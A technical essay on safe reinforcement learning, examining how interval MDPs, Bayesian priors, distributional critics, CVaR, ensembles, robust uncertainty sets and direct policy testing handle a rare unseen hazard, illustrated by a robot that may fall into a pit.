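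The method cannot discover unlisted transitions. The 6.25% is 1/16, so only the five possible moves received any weight. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but the proof assumes that the agent visits every reachable state and tries every action there infinitely often. A cautious agent tries to avoid doing this, and Mitta and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unreasonable where safety matters.

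### What "95%" refers to

A credible interval and a confidence interval can contain the same numbers but have different guarantees. As Petrik and Russell explain, the Bayesian guarantee treats the dataset as fixed and the environment as random, while the classical guarantee does the reverse. A 95% confidence interval must cover the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments in every environment that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a 95% credible interval only has to cover it 95% of the time on average across environments drawn from the prior.

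The difference matters in an environment that is unlikely under the prior. Suppose many robots each take "forward" 300 times on a tile with a fall rate of 0.5%. About 22% of them have no falls. With prior weight 0.01, each of these robots calculates an upper limit of 0.016%, so the credible interval misses the true rate at least 22% of the time. On a tile with a fall rate of 0.1%, it misses at least 74% of the time. The interval still has 95% coverage when averaged over the prior, because this prior gives a probability of only 1.5% to fall rates between 0.1% and 1%. But that average doesn't help someone whose robot is on such a tile. The Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time on either tile.

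One argument for the Bayesian approach is that a designer often has relevant knowledge, and ignoring it means running more trials. Suppose other robots have fallen twice in 10,000 trials on similar tiles. If the designer adds those trials to the prior, then after 300 clean trials the 95% limit on the fall rate is 0.046%. The risk over 20 steps is below 1%, so the robot may take the route at once. Without the earlier data, it would need 1,439 clean trials of its own.

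But if this particular tile has a fall rate of 0.5%, the prior is wrong, and its weight makes it slow to correct. The lemma from *EUBRL* gives the prior's share of the estimate after n trials as 10,000/(10,000 + n). The posterior mean would take about 9,700 further trials, with about 48 falls, to reach the level at which the shield should close the route. The designer could reduce the number of falls by counting each of the other robots' trials as a tenth of a trial, but she would then have to justify that fraction.

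Confidence intervals require independent trials and a list that includes the pit. A wrong list defeats both approaches, but a Bayesian model also assumes that the fall rates of real tiles follow a particular distribution. Repeated trials on one tile provide hardly any evidence about that distribution, and for a rare fall the Bayesian result depends heavily on it.

### Turning a posterior back into intervals

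Some methods combine the two approaches by learning a Bayesian model and then converting it into an interval MDP. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) do this for systems with continuous states in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*. They assume that the next state is f(x, u) + v, where x is the state, u the action, f an unknown smooth function and v random noise of limited size.

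Reed and Lahijanian learn f with deep kernel learning. A neural network transforms the state, and a Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeMDP uses for safety values, then predicts the next state from the result. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. They use a theorem to turn this standard deviation into a limit on the prediction error, which holds with a chosen probability if f is smooth enough and the designer knows a bound on its complexity. The guarantee then applies to every function within that bound, even one that is not a typical draw from the prior.

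To build the interval MDP, the program divides the state space into cells. For each cell and action, it predicts where all the points in the cell could go and enlarges that region by the error limit. The lower bound on the probability of reaching another cell includes only noise values that are certain to lead there, and the upper bound includes all those that might. The shield then repeatedly removes actions whose worst-case risk reaches 5%, until there are none left to remove. If this would leave a cell with no actions, the shield keeps the safest one.

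The first test of the shield used a simulated system with two dimensions and 1,000 data points for each action. In a million runs of 1,000 steps from random starting points, the shielded system never violated the safety rules. The second test used a simulated Earth observation satellite that had to keep its power above 20% and its reaction wheels within a speed limit. This test had six state variables, 35 actions, 125,000 data points for each action and 51,450 cells, and building the interval model took 17 hours. When 1,000 satellites chose their actions at random for up to ten orbits, all of them failed without the shield and none failed with it.

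The formal guarantee for the satellite covers only the next two one-minute steps. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all future times, the program found no safe action in any state. They suspect that the six variables leave out too much, such as the direction the wheels turn. Even for two steps, the program could not verify any action in 20.4% of the cells.

With this approach, the designer does not have to list each action's successors by hand, because they follow from the learned function and the noise. If the enlarged prediction does not touch a cell, the upper bound on the probability of reaching that cell is the probability that the error limit fails, which is about 2% with two dimensions and 99% confidence in each. But the designer still has to specify which cells are unsafe and how the noise is distributed. In the running example, the fall is part of the noise, since the robot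 usually moves ahead and very occasionally drops into the pit. If the designer's noise distribution covers only small deviations, the proof does not apply to this tile. The 2% bound might happen to exceed the 0.5% chance of a fall, but it would shrink if the designer demanded more confidence in the predictions.

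## Can a distributional model replace the intervals?

Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield required the designer to know how the noise was distributed. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns from experience the distribution of a run's total reward or cost. This distribution therefore covers how much damage the bad outcomes do, which a fall probability leaves out.

### From an average to a distribution

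Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the average total reward or cost that follows each action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argue for learning the whole distribution of that total. For costs, it satisfies the distributional Bellman equation

Z(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Z(S′, A′)

where Z(s, a) is the random total cost from state s and action a onwards, c(s, a) is the cost of the next step, S′ is the random next state and A′ is the action the policy takes there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. The equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

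Suppose a fall has a cost of 100, everything else has a cost of 0, and γ = 1. On the last step of the robot's route, the total cost is 100 with probability 0.5% and otherwise 0. One step earlier, the probability of a total cost of 100 is 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, or 0.9975%. Working back through all 20 steps gives a probability of 9.5%, as before.

A program can store only an approximation of such a distribution. A categorical representation fixes a list of possible totals, such as 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, and learns the probability of each. *Plasticine* (2025) describes how the algorithm C51 learns these probabilities. For each recorded transition, it applies the Bellman equation to the next state's distribution, moves the resulting probabilities back onto the listed totals and trains a neural network to match them. A quantile representation fixes the probabilities and learns the totals.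 With ten totals, for example, each stands for a tenth of the runs.

A quantile representation can lose a rare hazard even when the data contain it. With 32 values, standard quantile regression places the highest one at about the 98.4th percentile. One step of "forward" has zero cost up to the 99.5th percentile, so all 32 values are zero. They are also zero at every earlier step, because the next state's distribution already omits falls. A perfectly trained model would predict zero cost for the whole route, despite the 9.5% risk. The model would need more than 100 values to represent the fall. A categorical model can represent it as long as its list of possible costs includes 100, the cost of a fall.

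### The worst 1%

A policy that minimises the mean cost may accept a small chance of a disaster. A more cautious policy can minimise CVaR, here the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. A standard formula for it is

CVaR = min over b of ( b + E[max(Z − b, 0)] / α )

where E denotes the average and the best b is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For one step of "forward" and α = 1%, the best b is 0 and the average cost is 0.5, so CVaR is 0.5/0.01 = 50. Falls make up half of the worst 1% of cases, and the other half cost nothing.

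Suppose a safe detour always has a cost of 2 in lost time. A robot that minimises the mean cost goes "forward" (0.5 against 2), while one that minimises CVaR takes the detour (2 against 50). But a distribution fitted to the 300 trials without a fall gives every outcome of "forward" a cost of 0. Its CVaR is therefore 0 however small α is, and the robot goes "forward".

The fitted distribution describes the aleatoric uncertainty among recorded outcomes but leaves out the robot's epistemic uncertainty about outcomes it has not recorded. C51's network gives every listed cost a positive probability, but training on each clean trial pushes the probability of a cost of 100 closer to zero. The remaining probability depends on training details, so it is not a confidence bound.

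The error is easy to overlook in an average over many robots:

| Falls in 300 trials | Share of robots | Fitted CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 |
| One | 34% | 33 |
| Two | 25% | 67 |
| Three or more | 19% | 100 |

The average of the fitted values is 47, close to the true 50. But more than a fifth of the robots detect no risk, and their data are indistinguishable from those of robots on a harmless tile.

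### Exact distributions for known models

When the probabilities are known, a distribution can reveal differences that other measures miss. Consider two routes:

| Route | Chance of damage | Cost of the damage | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Minimising the probability of damage, as the shield does, favours B. Minimising the mean cost favours neither option, and minimising CVaR favours A. CVaR's advantage disappears if every accident has the same cost. With a fall as the only hazard, CVaR is 100 · min(1, p/α), which depends only on the fall probability p that the shield already calculates.

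*Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2023) added such calculations to PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models. To minimise CVaR, a policy must account for the costs it has already incurred, so the program adds a budget to each state and subtracts every cost from it. It solves the problem for 51 or 101 starting budgets and keeps the best one. It then follows the resulting policy forward through the model to calculate the cost distribution to a chosen accuracy.

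The following table compares policies that minimise the mean with policies that minimise CVaR:

| Case study | Mean cost | CVaR | Computing time for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 61.9 → 85.3 | 98.0 → 92.2 | under 1 s → 36 s |
| Submarine looking for treasure | 359.3 → 370.1 | 474.6 → 458.6 | under 1 s → 72 s |
| Drone on a surveillance mission | 123.8 → 134.9 | 168.8 → 169.1 | 4 s → 39 min |
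| Grid with obstacles | 402.7 → 402.9 | 479.2 → 478.4 | 97 s → 4.2 h |
| Robot with a limited battery | 184.0 → 184.6 | 382.0 → 380.9 | 108 s → 2.6 h |

In the betting game, the agent starts with 5 units of money, and its cost is 100 minus what it has at the end. The cautious policy lowers the average final sum from 38.1 to 14.7 but raises the average in the worst cases from 2.0 to 7.8. The drone's CVaR appears to get worse only because of an approximation error. The forward calculation gives the first policy a CVaR of 169.6, so the cautious policy is better by 0.5, but its mean cost is 11 units higher. In the grid with obstacles, the approximation error is about 2%, more than ten times the reported improvement.

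Elsayed-Aly and colleagues write that their approach "fully explores known models", but the forward calculation is only as complete as the model. If the model has no transition to the pit, the program will calculate, to any desired accuracy, that the route incurs no penalty.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow an action, so the agent does not need a model of the environment. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) train the critic to predict a distribution of future costs and require its CVaR to stay within a budget. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty weight times the estimated risk, and the weight rises when the estimate exceeds the budget. The paper reports that WCSAC controls risk better than methods based on expected cost.

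One version of WCSAC approximates the costs with a normal distribution, whose CVaR over the worst 1% is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. For one step of "forward", the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 7.05, which gives a CVaR of 19.3. The true value is 50, so the normal distribution underestimates the tail even when the critic's mean and variance are correct. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that uses quantile regression and reports excellent results in complex environments. This version doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs enough quantiles to represent a rare fall.

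*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out another weakness of WCSAC, which sets its penalty weight using the critic's own estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. For example, a robot with 300 clean trials has an estimated risk of zero, so the weight does not rise. The newer method combines several critics and adjusts the weight using the costs of actual episodes. This corrects a critic that underestimates recorded accidents, but it cannot correct for the pit if no episode includes a fall.

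Other methods change what the user can specify. The policy in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) takes the risk level as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious after training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) allows several definitions of safety. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) handles several limits at once, such as limits on collisions and energy use.

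### Does a better tail estimate make agents safer?

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms that limit only the mean cost. In three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) was between 110 and 455. The title describes only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in their results, in which an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. The other eight combinations exceeded the budget even on average.

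On a task with many hazards, they then tried four stricter approaches, including a critic with 32 quantiles that penalised the CVaR of each action. None of the policies brought the worst 10% within the budget. As the penalties grew, the reward approached zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

The results were better in simulated walking and running, where the agent had to stay below a speed limit. In the two tasks with the worst tails, a method with a quantile critic and optimistic exploration met the budget without losing most of its reward. But simpler methods that penalised the mean cost and used a stricter budget during training did the same, so a learned distribution was not necessary for controlling the tail. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

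Their tests used 100 episodes per trained policy, which is enough to expose the frequent violations in these tasks. A hazard that occurs in 0.5% of episodes has a 61% chance of never appearing in 100 episodes, and the measured CVaR could then also be zero.

### Learning a long-term constraint

A penalty only discourages unsafe actions. ATACOM, a control method for robots, instead converts each action that the agent proposes into one that respects a given constraint, using a model of how the robot moves. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to constraints that the robot learns. Their version, D-ATACOM, estimates

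V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ · max(k(sₜ), 0) ]

where k(sₜ) measures how badly the state at time t violates a safety rule and is zero or negative if the state is safe. V(s) is thus the expected total of future violations. Since the average can hide a dangerous tail, D-ATACOM learns a normal distribution around it and limits its CVaR to a threshold δ. It lowers δ when the robot's episodes exceed their cost budget and raises it when they stay below. It also keeps unsafe transitions in a separate memory, much like Lipton and colleagues' danger collection.

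Günster and colleagues tested D-ATACOM in three simulations with 25 random seeds each. In the first, a wheeled robot had to avoid another moving robot, and it was safer and better at its task with D-ATACOM than with the rival methods, including WCSAC. In air hockey, D-ATACOM was safer than the learned rivals but learned more slowly and scored less, because it avoided hitting pucks near the table's edge. The third task was to move a cart while balancing a pole. With a cost budget of 0.1 or 5, the agent balanced the pole but stayed where it started, so the main experiment used a budget of 40.

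These results are weak evidence that looking at the far tail helps. The best settings averaged over the worst 50% of the distribution in the navigation task and over the worst 90% in the other two. For a normal distribution, the average over the worst 90% is only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. The advantage in navigation may come more from the model of the robot's motion, which Günster and colleagues credit for most of the avoidance behaviour.

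With D-ATACOM, the designer doesn't have to work out which safe-looking states lead to violations later. But the environment still has to supply k, so a low tile that damages the robot without registering as a violation looks harmless. Günster and colleagues also acknowledge that robots must explore unsafe states to learn V, which makes training on real robots difficult.

### What an ensemble can disagree about

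One way to add epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. If model i predicts a cost with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the total variance is

average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term represents randomness within each model and the second represents disagreement between models. A planner can penalise either or both.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, train five neural networks to predict the next state. Each starts from different random values and learns from different batches of the data. The program simulates short runs, using one of the five networks at random for each step. From these runs it learns the certificate, which is a distribution of the worst future violation, where a value of zero or less means the agent stays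 safe. The spread of this distribution includes both randomness and disagreement among the networks.

The agent may take an action if a high quantile of the distribution, one or two standard deviations above the mean, is at most zero. Otherwise a backup policy that considers only safety takes over. If the distribution is normal and correct, two standard deviations correspond to a 97.7% chance of staying safe.

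In four simulated tasks with five random seeds each, the method had fewer violations during training than any of the seven rival methods. Removing either the distribution or the backup policy increased violations. Without the backup policy, a stricter quantile reduced violations and hardly changed the reward. Yu and colleagues base their safety argument on the assumption that the learned distribution covers the true value. Their experiments do not include a hazard that is absent from the training data.

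In the example of the robot's pit, five models that learn the frequencies from the 300 clean trials all agree, predicting 80%, 20% and zero. A common way to create disagreement is to train each model on a different random resample of the data, but every resample of a record without falls also has no falls, so even 5,000 models would agree. If the record contained one fall, each resample would have a 37% chance of missing it, and there would be a 90% chance that at least one of five models was trained without it. The ensemble would then disagree about the fall rate, but only after the robot had fallen once. The Good–Turing estimate behaved the same way.

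Neural networks with different starting values can disagree about a tile the robot has never visited. This disagreement is a useful warning that the tile is unfamiliar, but it does not identify the danger, and it may not appear. If all five networks were trained on a flat floor, they may all predict that the next tile is flat. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses an ensemble as a practical substitute for a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. It describes obtaining such a model as an open question, especially when conditions differ from those in the training data.

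The shape of the predicted distribution can also hide a hazard. Both papers use networks that predict a normal distribution for the next state. Suppose the pit is 100 cm deep and a network has learned from enough falls to predict the mean and variance of the robot's depth exactly, with a mean of 0.5 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The bottom of the pit would be 14 standard deviations from the mean, so the network would give it almost no probability even though its training data included falls.

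A learner with a fixed dataset can subtract a penalty for each kind of uncertainty from the expected reward. Suppose "forward" has an expected reward of 10 and 300 clean trials, so both penalties are zero. The detour has an expected reward of 9 but few trials, and it gets a penalty of 2 points for disagreement. The learner chooses "forward", which scores 10 against the detour's 7. The penalties protect the learner from actions with little data, but here they push it towards the pit, because the familiar action has a hazard that by chance does not appear in the data.

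A designer could make the models disagree by adding different imaginary falls to each model's data. These falls act as an informal prior, so the designer still faces the difficulty of deciding how many to imagine and which outcomes to include. Rigter and colleagues' planner, which applies CVaR to a Bayesian posterior, also depends on the choice of prior.

### Using intervals and costs together

Intervals limit how often an outcome can happen, and a cost distribution describes how bad the outcomes are. A learner can combine them by calculating CVaR for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. (Distributionally robust methods, despite their name, prepare for a set of possible distributions and need not learn a distribution of costs.) The next table applies several estimates of the fall rate to one step of "forward":

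| Source of the fall rate | Fall rate | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Distribution fitted to 300 clean trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian mean, weight 1 per successor | 0.33% | 0.33 | 33 | 6.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson upper bound | 1.22% | 1.22 | 100 | 24 |

Only the last row has a confidence guarantee, which comes from the interval. The cost distribution is most useful when the robot can suffer several kinds of known damage. If the robot scratches its casing in 10% of runs and breaks an arm in 1%, an interval MDP with a single unsafe set treats both as the same failure, while CVaR accounts for their different costs.

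The designer has neither a probability nor a cost for an outcome that nobody has named. If she names only "ahead" and "stay put", the 1.22% limit covers all possible surprises together, and the CVaR over the worst 1% is the cost she assigns to a surprise. Neither that cost nor the surprise's danger rating can be learned from the trials.

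## Do other uncertainty sets, or direct tests of a policy, cover unseen hazards?

A planner can prepare for a fall that has never occurred without estimating its probability. In distributionally robust planning, the designer chooses a radius ρ, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over all transition distributions within distance ρ of the estimated one. The calculation is the same as for an interval MDP, except that the adversary may pick any distribution inside this radius. The designer's choice of distance measure determines whether the adversary can assign positive probability to a fall into the pit.

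### Three ways to measure distance

After 300 clean trials, the robot's estimate q for "forward" is 80% for moving ahead, 20% for staying put and zero for falling. The total variation distance between q and a candidate distribution p is

½ · Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|

This is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move one percentage point of probability from the tile ahead to the pit. The set therefore allows a chance of falling of up to 1%, which includes the true rate of 0.5%.

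The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) · ln( p(s′) / q(s′) )

If p gives the pit any probability and q gives it none, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so the adversary cannot send the robot into the pit, however large the radius. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary can still raise the chance of staying put from 20% to 25.8%. The chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))² / q(s′), excludes the pit for the same reason.

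Swapping p and q lets the set include falls into the pit, because KL(q‖p) weights each outcome by its estimated probability, which is zero for the pit. If the adversary moves a fraction x of the probability to the pit, drawing proportionally from the two observed outcomes, the divergence is −ln(1 − x), and ρ = 0.01 permits x = 0.995%. KL(q‖p) is also tied to the recorded data, because e^(−n·KL(q‖p)) is the likelihood of the n recorded trials under p divided by their likelihood under q. With ρ = ln(40)/300, or 0.0123, the set permits a fall rate of up to 1.22%, the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

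Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the states are. Turning q into p means moving probability between states, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance it moves. If the pit is d tiles from the nearest recorded outcome, a radius of 0.01 tiles permits a fall rate of up to 1%/d.

| Set with radius 0.01 | Permitted fall rate per step | Worst case over 20 steps |
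|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1% | 18% |
| KL(p‖q), estimate of zero | 0 | 0 |
| KL(p‖q), estimate of one in a million | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| KL(q‖p), estimate of zero | 0.995% | 18% |
| Wasserstein, pit one tile away | 1% | 18% |
| Wasserstein, pit four tiles away | 0.25% | 4.9% |

The third row shows how sensitive KL(p‖q) is to the treatment of zeros. Replacing an estimate of zero with one in a million hardly affects an interval MDP over 20 steps, but with KL(p‖q) it raises the worst case from zero to 3.1%. With Wasserstein distance, the designer's choice of metric also matters. A shield with a 5% limit would block the route if the pit is one tile away and allow it if the pit is four tiles away. That makes sense if the robot's errors are small skids, but less sense for a state such as "motor burnt out", which has no natural location on the map.

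Total variation has two advantages for unseen hazards. The hazards share a single budget, so the adversary can assign a total probability of only 1% to ten pits, whereas separate intervals let it assign 9.4%. The designer can also add a catch-all state for unnamed accidents, and the adversary can send the robot there without the designer having to estimate how likely that is.

However, a fixed radius treats familiar and unfamiliar actions alike. The same 1% applies to "forward", to the detour and to crossing a tile that the robot has already crossed a million times without trouble. With a limit of 5%, the shield would allow routes of up to five steps and block all longer ones, wherever they lead. A radius calculated from each action's data would distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. But in much of the research on robust planning, the radius describes how far the real environment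 may differ from the training environment, so someone has to choose it, and more training data do not shrink it.

### A state that training never visits

Even when the set includes the pit, the robot may not know what to do after falling in. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make learning impossible. The learner in the paper collects data only in the training environment but must find the policy that does best in the worst environment within a total variation radius of it.

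Their proof uses two models, each with a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. The agent starts in the good state, and in training it always stays there. In the bad state it has two actions. One leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The models differ only in which action is better, action 0 in the first and action 1 in the second.

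In the worst environment, the agent drops from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ, so a robust policy must take the better way out of the bad state. But the agent never visits the bad state in training, so both models produce the same data. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift, because the worst environment has successor states that the training environment lacks.

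Suppose that ρ = 1%, p = 90% and q = 10%, and an episode has three steps. Choosing the wrong action in the bad state lowers the expected reward in the worst environment by 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.008. Since the data are identical, the learner chooses action 0 equally often in both models, but the action that is right in one model is wrong in the other. The losses in the two models therefore add up to 0.008 per episode, so at least one model has an average loss of 0.004 or more. After a million episodes, the total loss in that model is at least 4,000.

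Researchers call this total the regret. For a learner that improves, it grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, typically in proportion to √K, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Lu and colleagues prove that for longer episodes of H steps, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of ρHK in one of the models. The regret measures how badly each policy would do in the worst environment, and this loss does not appear in training, where the learner collects the full reward every time.

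For the robot, the bad state could be a shallow pit with two ramps, one of which is too slippery. A robot that trains in a hall without pits never learns which ramp to take. The tester can solve this by lowering the robot into a pit and letting it try both. Lu and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if the learner can sample any state and action, or has a dataset that covers the states it may encounter later. In both cases, someone must know which states to include.

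The running example is less severe because its training environment does contain the fall, and the 300 trials missed it by chance. However, Lu and colleagues explain that a very small probability is almost as bad as zero. If the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), the learner needs exponentially many episodes in H to learn anything about the bad state.

### When learning becomes possible

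Lu and colleagues show that learning is feasible if the worst state has a robust value of zero, meaning an agent starting there can expect no reward in the worst environment. They call this condition the vanishing minimal value assumption. A common special case is a fail-state, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave. For example, a robot at the bottom of a deep pit has nothing to learn there because all its actions are equally useless.

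The assumption works because, under total variation, the adversary moves probability to the worst state. If that state is worth zero, the robust value of an action equals 1 − ρ times its worst value over a different set of distributions, in which no successor's probability can exceed its training probability divided by 1 − ρ. A successor with zero probability in training therefore keeps zero probability, so training supplies the data the learner needs. The July 2026 revision of the paper applies this to inventory control, where an emergency state the system cannot leave satisfies the assumption.

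He, Liu and colleagues (2025) only partly remove this assumption in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. They replace it with a limit on the supremal visitation ratio. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state in the worst environment by the probability in training, and the ratio is the largest result. Their upper and lower bounds on regret both grow with the square root of this ratio, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the ratio.

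If the robot falls on 0.5% of steps in training and a total variation radius of 0.01 allows a rate of 1.5%, the ratio for the pit after one step is 3. If the training rate is 0.005%, the ratio is 201 and the robot needs about 67 times as many episodes. If the robot never falls in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. For KL sets, He and colleagues also assume a minimum transition probability.

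*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses KL and chi-squared sets without a fail-state or a limit on the visitation ratio. Ghosh et al. argue that rarely visited states do not cause the same trouble with these sets. He et al. disagree and prove that learning can be exponentially hard for them too.

A simple corridor example supports He and colleagues. At each of 20 steps, the robot has a 50% chance of leaving the corridor, and leaving is always better than staying. If it reaches the far end, it must choose between a good and a bad action. In training, it gets there about once in a million runs, and each extra step doubles the number of runs needed to see the end once. But a chi-squared set with radius 1 lets the adversary keep the robot in the corridor at every step, so in the worst environment it always reaches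 the end. The chi-squared bound of Ghosh and colleagues grows only with the fifth power of the number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with this example. Their KL bound avoids the conflict because it contains the factor e^(2H²), where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 10³⁴⁷ for 20 steps.

Studies with several agents have the same difficulty. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, prove that regret can again grow linearly with the number of episodes under total variation, and they assume fail-states to avoid it. They need no such assumption for KL sets, because the worst case in a KL set cannot include a successor state absent from training. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) keeps the vanishing minimal value assumption.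 The newer results therefore help with states that are rare in training. The learner still needs to know in advance that nothing useful can be done in a state that training never reaches, or the designer has to leave that state out of the set.

### Data from one tile, limits for another

A robot can learn about a tile it hasn't visited if the designer knows how that tile's transition probabilities depend on those of other tiles. Schnitzer and colleagues use parametric MDPs, which express each transition probability as a formula with shared unknown parameters. In their Mars rover example, the chance that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the rover's position, while θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two satellite channels.

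Suppose the robot skids sideways with the same probability θ on every tile. On an inner tile, a skid ends harmlessly on the next tile. On a tile beside the pit, half of all skids end in the pit, so the fall rate there is θ/2. If the robot skids three times in 300 trials on the inner tile, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for θ runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the fall rate beside the pit between 0.1% and 1.4%. The inner-tile trials therefore show that the robot can fall from the tile beside the pit, even if it has never fallen or visited that tile. Any number of trials on that tile without skids could not show this.

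Pooling data works only for transitions with identical formulas. The newer method turns every interval into a constraint on the parameters and keeps the parameter values that satisfy all the constraints. If the data put θ₁ between 0.1% and 1.2% and θ₁ + θ₂ between 0.3% and 1.5%, then θ₂ can be at most 1.4%, even if the robot has never visited a tile where θ₂ acts alone.

Finding the best policy for the resulting set is very hard in general, because the adversary must use the same parameter values everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use slightly larger sets that are easier to handle. One version uses the lowest and highest values of each formula as the bounds in an ordinary interval MDP. The larger sets keep the original confidence level, and the paper reports much tighter estimates than standard interval learning. Sharing parameters can leave far fewer quantities to estimate. In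 the paper's biggest aircraft benchmark, six parameters determine the probabilities of about 4.3 million transitions.

The method can also show that the designer's formulas are wrong. If the robot fell 20 times in 300 trials beside the pit, the fall rate there would be at least about 4%. That requires θ to be at least 8%, but the inner tile allows no more than 2.9%, so no value of θ satisfies both bounds. If the formulas are correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most δ, the chosen error probability.

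This check would not reveal a pit that the designer left out. The formula for the transition into the pit would be the constant zero, so the method would assign it an interval from zero to zero regardless of the data. Trials without a fall would be consistent with that interval, and even a recorded fall would not enter the constraints on the parameters. The designer must therefore supply the states, a formula for every transition, and parameters that stay fixed while the robot collects data. The benefit is that harmless events can provide evidence about dangerous ones if the formulas link them correctly.

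### Counting failed runs

Someone who only wants to know whether a finished policy is safe can do without a transition model. The tester fixes the policy, lets the robot complete n independent runs and records whether each one failed. As with single trials, a policy that fails with probability p per run completes all n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives an upper limit that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

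p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 5%, the limit is roughly 3/n. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs if one of them fails. On the 20-step route, where the true risk is 9.5%, the robot would pass the 59-run test only 0.27% of the time.

Testing the policy directly can need considerably less data than a transition model. The earlier two-sided intervals put only 2.5% of the error on the upper limit, and by that standard the test takes 72 runs, or 1,440 steps. The interval method needs almost the same number, 1,439 clean trials, when all 20 tiles share one fall probability. If the tiles differ, the interval method needs 28,780 trials, but the test still needs 72 runs because it only measures how often a run fails, not which tile is responsible.

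For the same reason, the limit covers hazards that nobody has named. A run counts as a failure whether the robot fell into an unmapped pit, lost its grip on a wet floor or wrecked its equipment on a tile the designer considered safe. The tester doesn't need a list of successors, a p_min or a description of the state. The robot doesn't need to sense moisture, as long as the floor is wet as often in the tests as in later use.

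The tester must still recognise a failed run. If an inspection after each run misses half of all failures, a 5% limit on detected failures allows an actual failure rate of 10%. The inspection may also miss damage that appears only weeks later. Testing therefore still requires a safety label, but only for the run as a whole, and an inspector can often supply it without knowing what caused the damage.

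Testing still reveals a failure only when one happens, and stricter limits on the failure rate require many more runs. A limit of 0.1%, for example, requires 2,995 runs without a failure.

### From tested buildings to a new one

A robot that passes its test in one building may fail in another. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, derive a guarantee for a new task from tests on other tasks. A task here is a complete environment, such as a building with its own floor and layout. The method assumes that the tested tasks and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may be unknown.

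The tester runs the fixed policy several times in each sampled task and calculates a lower confidence bound on its success rate there, using Clopper–Pearson if each run either succeeds or fails. The tester then counts how many of these bounds fall below a required level. A formula converts this count into a lower limit on the share of all tasks in which the policy reaches that level, allowing for the possibility that some of the bounds are wrong.

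Suppose the robot completes 1,000 runs without a failure in each of 200 buildings. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the lower bound on its success rate is 99.1% in each building. The formula guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time in about 92.8% of all buildings. If the tester knew the success rates exactly, the figure would be 97.7%. The 92.8% guarantee takes 200,000 runs, and the robot could still do worse in about one building in 14.

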